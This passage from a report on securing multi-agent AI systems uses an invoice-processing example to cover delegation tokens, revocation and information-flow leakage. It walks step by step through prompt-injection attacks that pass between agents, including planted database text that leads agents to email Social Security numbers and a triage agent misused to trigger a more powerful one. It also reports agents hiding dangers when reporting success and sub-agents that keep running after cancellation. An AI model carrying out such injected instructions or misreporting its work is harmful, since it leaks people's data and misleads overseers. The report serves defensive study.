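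*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a system that has discarded an origin cannot recover it later by checking the wording. The invoice application discards origins every morning, because the orchestrator receives a supplier's requirement in the same form as the amount and the account number. To preserve the origin, the inbox agent's software would have to label each requirement with its sender, and the orchestrator's software would have to pass that label to the records agent.

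### An early demonstration

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) had already shown in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* that sub-agents can make an attacker's request look trustworthy. They tested three open-source frameworks for building agent teams (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT). In the simplest version of the attack, a user asks the system to open a file. The attacker has put a fake error message in it, saying that the system must run the file before anyone can view it. The file-reading agent passes this on as an error report. The orchestrator relies on such reports to decide what to do next, so it has another agent run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

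When the attack started from a web page, it succeeded in 45 to 64 percent of runs, depending on the orchestrator, compared with at most 1 percent for ordinary prompt injections. GPT-4o never ran the attack's code when a user directly asked it to, but teams of agents built on GPT-4o ran it in 58 to 90 percent of the web-page attacks.

One agent's refusal didn't always protect the system. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it. A third agent then ran it. In several other runs, the coding agent noted the danger in the code but reported only success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code.

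The models are from 2024 and long out of date. Triedman and colleagues also used the frameworks largely with their default settings, whereas a company would normally restrict what each user can access.

### A leak despite access control

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, February 2026) added that restriction. Its system has an orchestrator, a database agent that turns questions into queries, and a notification agent that sends email. The database has a public table of employees and departments and a private table that includes Social Security numbers. The database agent can read only what the person using the system has the right to read. When an ordinary employee uses it, the agent can't read the private table or even detect that it exists, so the employee can't extract the numbers however the request is worded.

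The attacker therefore has to wait for someone with more access:

1. The attacker places an instruction in the department field of the public table.
2. A user who may read the private table asks a harmless question, such as which department an employee works in.
3. The database agent reads the planted text while answering, follows it and retrieves the Social Security numbers.
4. It returns the numbers to the orchestrator with a direction to email them.
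5. The orchestrator has the notification agent send them to the attacker.

The researchers wrote ten such instructions, each in two versions, one for an attacker who knows the database's layout and one for an attacker who doesn't. They combined these with five harmless questions and three database sizes and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model (10 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 10). A run counted as a leak only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address.

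The main measure is the expected number of queries per leak, which is the number of runs divided by the number of leaks, rounded up. A value of 18 means roughly one query in 18 leaks the data. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one leak in 18 queries is 1 − (17/18)¹⁸, or about 64 percent. The table shows the range across the three database sizes.

| Model | Queries per leak, layout known | Queries per leak, layout unknown |
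|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 at one size, no leaks at the others | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

Hiding the layout helped somewhat, but three of the five models still leaked. The size of the database had no consistent effect. o4-mini leaked only once in 3,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked, and it often identified the planted text as suspicious. These are good results, but the test used only ten instructions, and a real attacker can keep writing new ones.

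Naik and colleagues warn that low rates can mislead, because even one leak per 500 queries could expose the data within five days at a company of 100 people. The estimate appears to assume that everyone makes one query a day, that each query meets the planted text, and that every user may read the private table. If only a few users may read it, the leak would take longer. The attack could also attract attention, since the models answered harmless questions less accurately when the database contained planted text. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from at least 92 percent to between 62 and 78 percent. But the email might already have gone out by the time a user noticed a strange answer.

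### Mixed models and the effect of an orchestrator

Naik and colleagues also built teams that combined the most robust model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4, with the most vulnerable, GPT-4.1-mini. When GPT-4.1-mini was the orchestrator and Sonnet 4 ran the other agents, four of the six test settings produced no leaks, and the other two required 84 and 250 queries per leak. When the roles were reversed, a leak took 6 to 16 queries.

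According to the paper, GPT-4.1-mini, as the database agent, paraphrased the planted instruction before passing it on, which hid the signs that might have alerted Sonnet 4. The invoice company uses its cheaper model to read the mail. If the same pattern holds for its models, it would be safer to use the more expensive one as the inbox agent.

The researchers removed agents from the system to find out how much the orchestrator itself matters. The system can't send email without a notification agent, so they changed the attacker's goal to copying the private numbers into the public table. The next table compares a database agent working alone with one under an orchestrator. In both cases, the attacker had this goal and didn't know the layout.

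| Model | Queries per leak, database agent alone | Queries per leak, with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12–42 | 8–13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23–39 | 24–62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 167–250 | 42–63 |
| o4-mini | 250 at two sizes, no leaks at the third | 225–500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | 78–500 |

The orchestrator made leaks more frequent with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4, and less frequent with Gemini. Its effect with o4-mini was mixed. The differences were mostly small when the attacker knew the layout, but a test of the database agent alone would still have been a poor guide to how often the whole system leaked.

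Sonnet 4's perfect record also applies only to email. When the attacker knew the layout and wanted the numbers copied, it leaked about once every 9 to 15 queries, with or without an orchestrator. The researchers hypothesize that training against phishing made the model more cautious with unfamiliar email addresses.

### Why checking the user's rights would not have helped

The access control in OMNI-LEAK worked as designed. The user who asked about the department was allowed to read the private table, so the database correctly returned the numbers to an agent working for that user. There was no confused deputy under the condition that compares the user's rights with the agent's, but there was one under the more general condition, because the attacker whose instruction caused the query had no right to the numbers.

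A company therefore can't solve the problem just by having agents act with the user's rights instead of through their own accounts. In the invoice application, that change would stop the clerk from getting a colleague's address through the records agent. But if the finance manager is allowed to read staff records and starts the morning run, the agents would have the manager's access when following any planted instruction.

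This attack would also break other rules from Siu and colleagues. One rejects an action if the instruction behind it came from an unauthenticated source and the action doesn't serve the user's task. Another rejects a flow of information to a destination that isn't allowed to receive it. To apply the first rule, the system must identify which text caused an action and where that text came from. Siu and colleagues describe these abilities as ideals that real defences only approximate. Ji and colleagues' SEAgent, for example, tracks the flow of information between agents and tools.

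A system can also check the action itself, whoever requested it. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a chain in which a validator approves tasks and an executor carries them out on a store of emails. They replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals. Without further checks, the executor carried out every unsafe task. They then required a signed token limited to a single task and compared each action with a separate list of permitted actions and resources. With these checks, the executor carried out none of the unsafe tasks.

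When the attacker also had the signing key, the list alone stopped every attack, while the token alone stopped none. Safin and colleagues conclude that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". However, the study is small, and without checks the attack succeeded every time because the forging routine approved everything. The list also classified all 60 test tasks correctly, which a company's own list probably wouldn't do.

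A second attack in the same study put a false approval in a document that another agent retrieved. The attack never caused an unsafe action, but it made the validator so strict that it blocked about half of the legitimate tasks. Adding an agent that removed such claims reduced that share to 7 percent. With this agent in place, the validator approved about 4 percent of the unsafe tasks, but the later checks stopped them.

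A list of permitted actions could have stopped OMNI-LEAK if it had excluded emailing Social Security numbers to an outside address. Such a list is less useful when the harmful action looks like an ordinary one. For example, a list that allows payments up to $10,000 would allow payment of a known supplier's inflated $9,000 invoice.

### Results on newer models

All five models in the OMNI-LEAK tests came out in the first half of 2025, so their leak rates are a poor guide to current products. The tests are also hard to repeat. *MAS-Guard* (2026), which presents a system of safeguards for agent teams, had to reconstruct the OMNI-LEAK system from its description and write new attacks, because the version available at the time had no code or data.

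Tests of single agents give some idea of how newer models respond to planted instructions. In one set of tasks that included legal filings, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that indirect attacks succeeded about 58 percent of the time against GPT-5.4, 56 percent against Gemini 3 Pro and 10 to 13 percent against Claude Opus 4.6. One of the most effective attacks changed the recipient of a confidential email. An attacker would want the invoice company's mail agent to make the same change.

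A low rate for a single agent may say little about a team, as He and colleagues found with Claude Code.

Stronger defences can also make agents less useful. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extended CaMeL, a defence that keeps outside text from changing an agent's plan, to systems with several agents. On 112 ordinary tasks, the extended defence reduced the success rate of Claude Fable 5 from 88 to 68 percent and that of GPT-5.5 from 88 to 80 percent, although the drop for GPT-5.5 could be due to chance.

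### Two cases from deployed products

Companies use ServiceNow's Now Assist for tasks such as IT support. By default, its agents run with the rights of whoever starts the conversation. The Hacker News reported in November 2025 that Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, had found a way to exploit this.

Costello set up an account that could file support tickets but not read other people's, and filed a ticket containing an instruction. An administrator then had an agent process the ticket. The agent read the instruction, and the platform found a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into Costello's own, where the low-privilege account could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, the agents gave a user the administrator role and sent data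 out by email.

By default, the platform put agents that served the same chat channel into one team and let them discover one another, so nobody had to connect the two agents deliberately. A review of the first agent alone would therefore have missed the danger.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk. The company had a point, since every action was within the administrator's rights. But permitted actions also caused the harm in OMNI-LEAK and at Tymshare, where the operating system followed its rules when it let the compiler overwrite billing information.

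AppOmni sells software that monitors such agents. Costello demonstrated the attack in a test setup, and it works only if the agents' tools can act without a person's approval. Costello recommends requiring approval for tools that change records or send email, and dividing agents into teams by task.

The second case involves an agent with its own account. Google's public code repository for its Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, used one agent to sort code contributions from the public. This agent could add comments and labels. Another, more powerful agent responded only to comments from trusted people, such as the project's maintainers. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains that the sorting agent posted from an account with trusted collaborator status. An outsider could therefore submit a contribution whose description led the sorting agent to post a comment that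 started the more powerful agent.

Lisichkin, who works for the security company Pillar Security, reproduced the attack in a copy of Google's setup. At first the sorting agent followed the project's contribution guidelines instead of the planted instruction, but it complied when the instruction looked like part of those guidelines. The second agent could run any command on its machine, which let the attacker take its access token. With that token, an attacker could edit other people's comments and approve changes, making malicious code appear to have passed a review. A maintainer would still have had to merge the code.

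Within days of this discovery, the repository gained two more agents with a similar weakness. One analysed problems that the public reported and, as before, posted from a trusted account. The other wrote fixes when a request came from that account. An attack on them could have exposed several credentials, including a key to a Google Cloud project.

Google accepted both reports in June 2026. It declined to pay a reward for the first because the attack depended on deceiving a maintainer, but it credited the finding and made the repository more secure. It judged the second problem less serious than it appeared because code had to pass internal review before reaching the codebase, and it confirmed a fix in July. In August, two weeks after Lisichkin's account appeared, Saboo and Dong (2026) warned developers in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* that traditional perimeter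 security can't show how an agent behaves internally. Their article was general guidance for the toolkit's users, not a reply to Pillar.

Pillar calls its finding the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. The vulnerable agents were in production, but the first attack was demonstrated in a copy. Costello had also described a similar attack on a commercial product nine months earlier.

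The check protecting Google's more powerful agent correctly identified the account that posted the comment, but it couldn't detect that an outsider had caused the agent using that account to post it. Lisichkin recommends giving agents their own identities with narrow permissions instead of accounts with a collaborator's privileges. That would have kept the sorting agent from starting the more powerful one, because its comments would no longer have counted as coming from a trusted person.

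## Delegation without handing over too much power

An agent with its own narrow account, as Lisichkin recommends, still has to act for someone. In the invoice application, the clerk wants suppliers paid, and the agents need enough of the clerk's power to pay them. Delegation means giving another agent a task together with some of the power needed to do it. It is hard to hand over only the power the task needs at every step of the chain.

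### Borrowed credentials

The quickest way to let an agent act for the clerk is to give it the clerk's password. *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US standards agency, describes this as common with both personal and work credentials.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones et al., 2020), the internet standard RFC 8693, calls this kind of arrangement impersonation. An agent that impersonates the clerk has all the clerk's rights within some defined context, and whoever receives its requests can't tell the two apart. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the recipient can see that it is acting for the clerk.

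A company can limit impersonation to certain actions, a short time or a single use. But the log won't show that the agent was involved, and if the agent has the clerk's password, the company can't revoke the agent's access without changing that password for the clerk.

### Each step passes on less

Attenuation is the narrowing of power at each step of a delegation. A credential's scope is the set of actions it covers. If the clerk gives the orchestrator scope S₁, the orchestrator passes on S₂ and the next agent passes on S₃, the rule is:

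S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ S₃

The symbol ⊇ means that each set contains the one after it, so no agent can pass on more than it received. What an agent can actually do also depends on the user's permissions, U, and the agent's own, A:

effective rights = U ∩ A ∩ S

The symbol ∩ keeps only the actions that appear in all three sets. S is the part that reflects the task.

Suppose the clerk may pay suppliers up to $10,000 and starts the run in which the packaging firm's $6,400 invoice arrives.

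| Hop | Scope passed on |
|---|---|
| Clerk to orchestrator | Read this morning's invoices and supplier records, and make payments of up to $10,000 to known suppliers, until noon |
| Orchestrator to payments agent | Pay the packaging firm $6,400, once, within ten minutes |
| Payments agent to payment software | The same payment, within one minute |

The orchestrator can't make payments because it has no payment permission of its own, but it can pass the scope to the payments agent, which can make them. If the clerk's own limit were $5,000, the payment would fail even though the payments agent may pay up to $10,000.

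The rule also blocks a check the company wants. The clerk may not read staff records, so the records agent can't read them while working for the clerk, and therefore can't check which department placed the order. Under the same rule, Hardy's compiler could not have recorded its usage statistics. The company could let the records agent use its own rights for this step, but that would bring back the confused deputy problem. It could instead give the clerk a narrower permission, such as asking whether a named employee's department buys packaging and getting a yes or no.

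### What a token records

OAuth systems carry this information in tokens, which are sets of statements, usually signed, that a program presents with a request. An authorization server issues them. In the last hop above, the payments agent sends the server the token it received from the orchestrator and a second token that identifies the payments agent itself. It gets a new token in return, which looks roughly like this:

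```
{
  "sub": "clerk",
  "aud": "payment-software",
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "exp": "09:06",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The first line identifies the clerk, the person the request is for. The "aud" entry identifies the service that should accept the token, and "exp" gives the token's expiry time. The outer "act" entry identifies the agent acting now, and the one nested inside it identifies the agent that acted before it.

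If an agent sends only the user's token, the server issues a new token that identifies only the user, which is impersonation. If the agent also sends its own token, the server's policy determines whether the new token identifies both the user and the agent.

The scope "payments.create" is as coarse as "email.send", but an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can add structured details of a single transaction. Surapani and colleagues regard it as a partial solution because it doesn't connect the transaction to the task the user described. When a program requests a token to read at one service and pay at another, it is requesting permission to do both at each service, because the standard combines every scope with every service.

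### When one hop drops the limit

Surapani and colleagues describe an invoice case in which S₁ covers only reading, but the orchestrator passes on a payment request without that limit. In the invoice application, the outcome of such a request would depend on how the payments agent gets its credential.

If the payments agent has to exchange the orchestrator's token, and the server compares the requested scope with the old one, the server will refuse because S₁ doesn't include paying. If the payments agent uses its own service account instead, the payment software never receives that limit, and the payment goes through. The payment also goes through if the server looks up the payments agent's standing permissions and ignores the incoming scope. RFC 8693 doesn't rule this out, since it mentions a narrower token only as one possible result of an exchange and leaves the policy to each company.

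Surapani and colleagues call the general problem authority drift. By the time a request reaches a tool, the permission behind it has become broader, longer-lasting or harder to trace than the one the user granted.

### What the standard leaves open about earlier agents

The token above names the orchestrator as an earlier actor, but the payment software must ignore that when deciding whether to pay. Under RFC 8693, earlier actors are "informational only", and access decisions may consider only the current actor and the token's top-level statements. So a company can't use the token's record of earlier actors to block payments whenever an agent that reads strangers' mail appears earlier in the chain.

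The standard also doesn't explain how to verify the history. A company with a single authorization server can trust its own entries. But if a supplier's agent arrives with a token from the supplier's server, the invoice company has to trust that the earlier names are correct. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose six ways to preserve and validate the history, which differ in how much of it they disclose. Full disclosure can put privacy at risk. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, warns that the information that services exchange to establish trust in an agent could let them link one person's activities across contexts.

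Even a perfect delegation history would omit the supplier whose invoice prompted the payment, because the supplier never held a token. The supplier's influence would appear only in a record of what the agents read.

### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

Capability tokens build the narrowing into the token itself. A well-known design, the macaroon, dates from 2014. The issuer creates a token with an identifier and signs it with a secret key *k*. Any holder can then add a caveat, which is a restriction such as "only the packaging firm" or "only before 9:06", and compute a new signature from the old one:

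s₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, caveat 1)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, caveat 2)

HMAC is a function that combines a key and a text into a short code, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. Each holder passes on the caveats and the latest signature, but not the earlier signatures. The service that checks the token knows *k*, so it can recompute the whole sequence of signatures and confirm that the request satisfies every caveat. An agent that received s₂ can add a third caveat, but it can't remove the second without s₁, which it doesn't have.

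The orchestrator can therefore narrow the payments agent's power without contacting a server. But the payment software has to be able to interpret the caveats, and somebody has to choose useful ones. Surapani and colleagues note that a capability as broad as "email API" still grants too much.

### Checking at the moment of each action

A token issued at nine o'clock reflects the task as it stood then. By the fiftieth step, the clerk may have changed the instructions or the task may be complete. This is another reason for software outside the model to check every call. Surapani and colleagues see training a model to resist hostile instructions as a useful first filter, but not as enforcement, because the model follows that training only with some probability.

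Choosing where to put the check involves a trade-off. Software close to the model has access to the task, but an agent may be able to reach a tool by a route that avoids the check. The check can reliably stop a payment if it runs close to the payment system, but the software there may have little information about why the agent is making the payment.

Asking a person to approve every action is a poor substitute. NIST compares constant approval requests to attacks in which criminals send login prompts until the victim accepts one. Surapani and colleagues would reserve human approval for high-risk actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. But the invoice application exists to make payments and email suppliers, so its main actions would still need approval. The company would need a threshold, like the finance manager's existing $10,000 one.

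### Stopping a task halfway

Suppose the clerk notices a forged invoice at 9:05 and cancels the run. Revoking the orchestrator's token may not affect the tokens that other agents obtained with it, because under RFC 8693 an exchange is a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one. A company can pass revocations down the chain, but it has to add that feature itself. Without it, a payments agent that obtained a one-hour token for the whole batch at 9:00 can keep paying for another 55 minutes.

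Shutting down the orchestrator may not stop the agents it started. A payments agent that runs as a separate program can become an orphaned sub-agent, which keeps running after the agent that started it has stopped. It may never receive the cancellation, because its instructions came from the orchestrator. The problem is worse if the payments agent uses a service account, because that account's permissions never depended on the orchestrator.

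Short token lifetimes limit the damage an agent can do if it keeps working after its run has ended. One example in RFC 8693 uses a token that is valid for a minute. With such a token, the agent could finish the payment in progress but would have to request another token for the next one, and the server could refuse because the run is over. However, tokens may also expire during legitimate work.

Surapani and colleagues list other events that should trigger revocation, including a leaked credential, a detected injection and a change to the agent's model or tools, though revocation can't recover money already transferred.

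### Tests of a delegation broker

*Delegation Without Trust*, dated 31 August 2026, tests several of these ideas together. It assumes that an attacker fully controls the model's output and examines whether the agent can still exceed its delegated power. In the baseline system, the main agent has one broad token, passes it unchanged to sub-agents, and relies on the model's reasoning to decide what is permitted. All four attacks on the baseline succeeded: a confused deputy, a stolen token, a privilege escalation and a compromised sub-agent.

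The researchers then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. Each time one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a short-lived token with a narrower scope, tied to the receiving agent's cryptographic identity so that a thief can't use it elsewhere. The broker checks the token at every tool call, and revoking a token also revokes those derived from it. The broker stopped all four attacks and 11 direct attacks on its own design, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

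The researchers also simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 with the broad token and an average of 1.5 with the broker. The 1.5 is just the average number of actions in a simulated task, because the broker allowed exactly the actions each task included. More importantly, this average doesn't grow when a company adds tools.

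The tests used a scripted agent instead of a real model, and the researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. A thief who could also present the victim's identity could still use a stolen token. The broker doesn't check why an agent acts, so it can only have stopped the confused deputy attack because the misuse fell outside the delegated scope.

The researchers found no built-in limits on delegated power in three agent frameworks. They ran LangGraph, a popular one, with the scripted agent and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen.

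Surapani and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion after reviewing 89 sources selected from about 180. They found few documented deployments that reliably let a company trace each consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. Because their review is narrative rather than systematic, it can't show how common each failing is. They also caution that the agreement on narrowing power each time it is passed on comes from a few early proposals.

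### Standards in December 2026

No finished standard covers all of this. *Delegation Without Trust* checked nine standards and token designs against eight requirements, including a traceable delegation chain, permissions that narrow at each hop, and revocation. None met all eight. RFC 8693 records the chain, macaroons narrow permissions, and SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs cryptographic identities, ties credentials to a program. The individual ratings are rough, since the paper rates revocation in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as partial in one table and absent in another.

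The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, has received several proposals. IDPro's *Assembly Required* argues that the necessary standards already exist and only need assembling. It presents the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which treats agents as workloads, the running programs that companies already know how to identify. According to Flanagan's *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026), AIMS began as a personal draft, but an IETF working group is now developing it. Flanagan also describes two independent proposals, both named AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, a separate standards body.

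Drafts on recording the chain are less advanced. The June version of the proposal by Prasad and colleagues expires on 17 December 2026. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) sought a consistent way to represent acting agents, but the first version lapsed on 1 November. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), whose co-authors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, covers agents that act for themselves but not agents that act for a user. The IETF's OAuth group held a series of meetings in September that touched on agents, but Flanagan (2026) points out in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussing a proposal doesn't make it a standard. At a later IETF meeting in San Francisco, participants discussed a more basic confusion between the identity of a piece of software and the identity of one running copy. The difference matters when an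 agent creates sub-agents.

MCP's July 2026 revision refined authorization in six ways, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*. The protocol restricts each token to one server, but *Delegation Without Trust* found no mechanism in it for narrowing power when one agent delegates to another. The paper also cites measurements by Zhou and colleagues, who found that over 40 percent of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools without any authentication. All 119 OAuth servers they tested had at least one flaw.

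NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, began its work on the subject in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens in general. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. A blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. In mid-November, the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), still invited comments and listed a draft project description as a future step. For now, a company that builds an invoice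 application has to combine the parts itself.

### Misuse within the scope

An agent with a narrow token can still do harm within the token's scope. In the case of the leaked staff record, letting the mail agent email only the packaging firm wouldn't help if that firm had sent the hostile invoice, but limiting the records agent to names and departments would help.

Payments are harder to protect. The scope in the second hop specifies $6,400 because that is the amount on the invoice. If the company had ordered only $4,600 worth of packaging, the payment would be wrong even though every token in the chain followed the attenuation rule, because the supplier's invoice set the amount. The company can fix this weakness by taking the amount from its own purchase order. Even without that fix, it would lose $1,800 to a supplier it knows, whereas a hijacked agent with broad access could send much larger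 sums to anyone.

Someone also has to define the scope before the work begins. Surapani and colleagues point out that an instruction such as "triage these tickets" gives a goal but not the permitted operations, recipients or time limits. Some recent systems derive these limits from the user's words, but those words may be ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt may produce limits that are too broad. If the limits are too narrow, the agent has to keep asking for more permissions, and tired users may approve broad access just to stop the requests.

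This objection has less force for routine work such as invoice processing. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used a fixed sequence of tasks, and a company can write the scopes for such a sequence once and test them. The objection mostly stands for an orchestrator that plans freely.

Narrow scopes can also add up to a broad one. The subset rule applies to each token separately, so, like the $10,000 limit, it doesn't prevent split payments. The payment software has to prevent them by keeping a running total for the clerk's original grant and refusing any payment that would take the total over what the grant allows. Information is harder to limit in this way. An agent with separate permissions to read calendars, emails and contacts may infer things that no single source discloses, and Surapani and colleagues consider limiting such combinations one of the main unresolved problems.

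## Information that reaches agents and people who should not have it

Payment software can keep a running total because every payment passes through it, but no single program handles every transfer of information. Once the records agent returns a staff record, the orchestrator has a copy, and the database's access list doesn't control what happens to that copy.

### Who may read, and where the content may go

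Access control determines who may read something, while information-flow control determines where the content may go afterwards, even if an agent has summarized or reworded it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares access control to a gate that can only allow or deny. An agent that deploys software may legitimately need to read a secret key, so access control has to allow this. The company still needs a rule that the key may go only to the deployment service.

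Passing copies of data among agents and recipients does little harm when they all have the same rights. In the invoice application, almost every hand-off is between parties with different rights. The records agent is allowed to read salaries, the orchestrator is not allowed to read any data, and the mail agent writes to people outside the company. As a company divides access more finely, its agents more often pass content to agents or people who could not have read the original.

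### Leaks without an attacker

An application can leak information by answering an ordinary question helpfully. Suppose a supplier asks why an order is late, and the application answers that the buyer is recovering from surgery. The buyer told the personnel department about the surgery to arrange leave, and would not expect the supplier to hear of it. This is leakage across contexts, in which information shared under one set of expectations reaches a setting where different ones apply. The idea comes from Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the context in which it was first shared.

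An often-quoted leak rate of about 40 percent comes from *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah et al., 2023). The researchers wrote 20 meeting transcripts in which three people discuss a secret about a fourth, who joins later. They told a model to summarize each meeting for everyone and to respect privacy. GPT-4 included the secret in 39 percent of its summaries. For 80 percent of the meetings, at least one of ten summaries included it. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't help.

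That model is long obsolete, but the problem persists. *Trilemma* (2026) put agents in a workplace chat where a private conversation showed that one colleague, Alice, did not want to work with another, Bob. The agents had instructions not to disclose personal information, but of 135 agents that settled on a particular alternative task, 41 disclosed her preference, usually to explain why they couldn't take the other task, and mostly in a channel that Bob reads. Early in a run, the agents usually reasoned correctly about what to keep private. Confidentiality instructions did protect Alice's preference, but they also made the agents deceive more.

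*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 265 scenarios in which a team shares a system of agents. Each fact has labels for whether the task requires it and which team members may see it. Every task can be completed without leaking anything, and the agents had strong instructions to protect privacy. In the arrangement closest to the invoice application, each user has an agent and all messages pass through a coordinator. The table shows results for this arrangement and counts a leak if it occurred in any of three runs.

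| Model | Unneeded facts shared | Hidden facts that reached the wrong user | Needed facts gathered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 16% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 18% | 13% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% | 11% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16% | 17% | 78% |

Across all models and arrangements, between 80 and 100 percent of runs either leaked something or missed a needed fact. That range overstates how often runs leaked, since a run could fail just by missing a fact. The scenarios are also synthetic, and human annotators agreed only 81 percent of the time with the labels for who may see a fact, so some of the counted leaks are debatable.

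The most useful result is that facts that are or seem related to the task leak far more often than unrelated ones. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked as a single agent, it passed on 0.2 percent of the personal facts unrelated to the task, 36 percent of the private details attached to a needed fact, and 43 percent of the facts that seemed relevant but weren't. By this pattern, if a supplier asked about a late order, the invoice application would be unlikely to volunteer a buyer's salary but more likely to mention the surgery, because it explains the delay.

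Gupta and colleagues' tasks could all be completed without leaking private information. *MAGPIE* (2025) tested agents in negotiations, where withholding private information can lead to a worse outcome. GPT-5 leaked 35 percent of the private information under vague instructions, and still leaked 25 percent when the instructions listed the private items and set penalties for disclosing them.

### Leaks between the agents

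A company that checks only what its application sends out may miss most of the leaks inside it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In a typical scenario, the agents had access to 29 sensitive fields but needed only three. A single agent included an unneeded field in its final answer in 43 percent of runs. With a coordinator and a worker agent, the final answer included one in only 27 percent of runs, but the messages between the two agents did in 69 percent. In 42 percent of runs, an internal channel leaked data even though the final answer did not.

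Attacks barely changed these rates. The messages leaked in 69 percent of runs with no attack and in 66 percent under the strongest attacks. Elsewhere the paper reports lower rates, 28 to 35 percent, for four agent frameworks in attack-free tests. It attributes the gap to attacks, but its own breakdown doesn't support that. The models are also from the GPT-4o generation, so the exact rates matter less than the difference between messages and answers.

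El Yagoubi and colleagues count any field the task doesn't need as a leak, even in a message between two agents of the same company. This standard is strict but reasonable for the invoice application, where the orchestrator has no right to staff records and any agent that receives one may pass it on. Unneeded copies can also end up in logs or in a memory that several agents share. When Gupta and colleagues gave agents both private and shared memory, the agents gathered more of the needed facts, but the share of hidden facts that reached the wrong user rose from 15–28 percent to 36–50 percent.

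A filter on outgoing text does not stop internal leaks. In one comparison by El Yagoubi and colleagues, such a filter cut leaks in final answers from 48 to 1 percent but left the internal leak rate at 31 percent. An agent can also leak information while completing its task successfully. In *PrivacyFlow* (2026), the agent completed its task in 67 of the 87 violations observed.

### Harmless fragments that reveal a secret

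Leakage by aggregation occurs when someone combines harmless pieces of information to learn a secret, much as harmless permissions can combine to allow a harmful action. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example with three agents. The first matches customer numbers to names, the second knows what each customer bought, and the third knows which conditions appear in insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and infer that he may be worried about his heart. In general, the secret depends on all the answers and on what the questioner already knew, so no agent can recognise it from its own answer alone.

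Patil and colleagues tested defences on 119 scenarios, designed to be half harmful and half useful, with three models as defenders. Two of the models, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, blocked only 31–39 percent of sensitive queries when they reasoned step by step. Telling agents to infer what the questioner might be trying to learn raised the share blocked to 89–97 percent, but lowered the share of legitimate requests that succeeded from 64–76 percent to 53–62 percent. The best compromise let the agents pool their histories of questions and answers and let any one of them veto a reply. It blocked 86–90 percent of sensitive queries, and 66–70 percent of legitimate requests succeeded.

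The attacker in these tests received a correct plan for combining the answers, so real attackers would probably do worse. The pooled history also has a drawback, because each agent learns what the others have disclosed. Outsiders can sometimes get private information without asking an agent for anything. *Loose Lips* (2026) describes a test called MosaicLeaks, in which an observer reconstructs private company facts from the queries that a research agent sends to outside tools.

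### Labels that travel with the content

A flow label attaches a restriction to the content itself, so that the restriction still applies after a hand-off. In the simplest version, labels are numbers, and a higher number means stricter secrecy. An agent's output carries the strictest label among its inputs:

label(output) = max(label(input₁), …, label(inputₙ))

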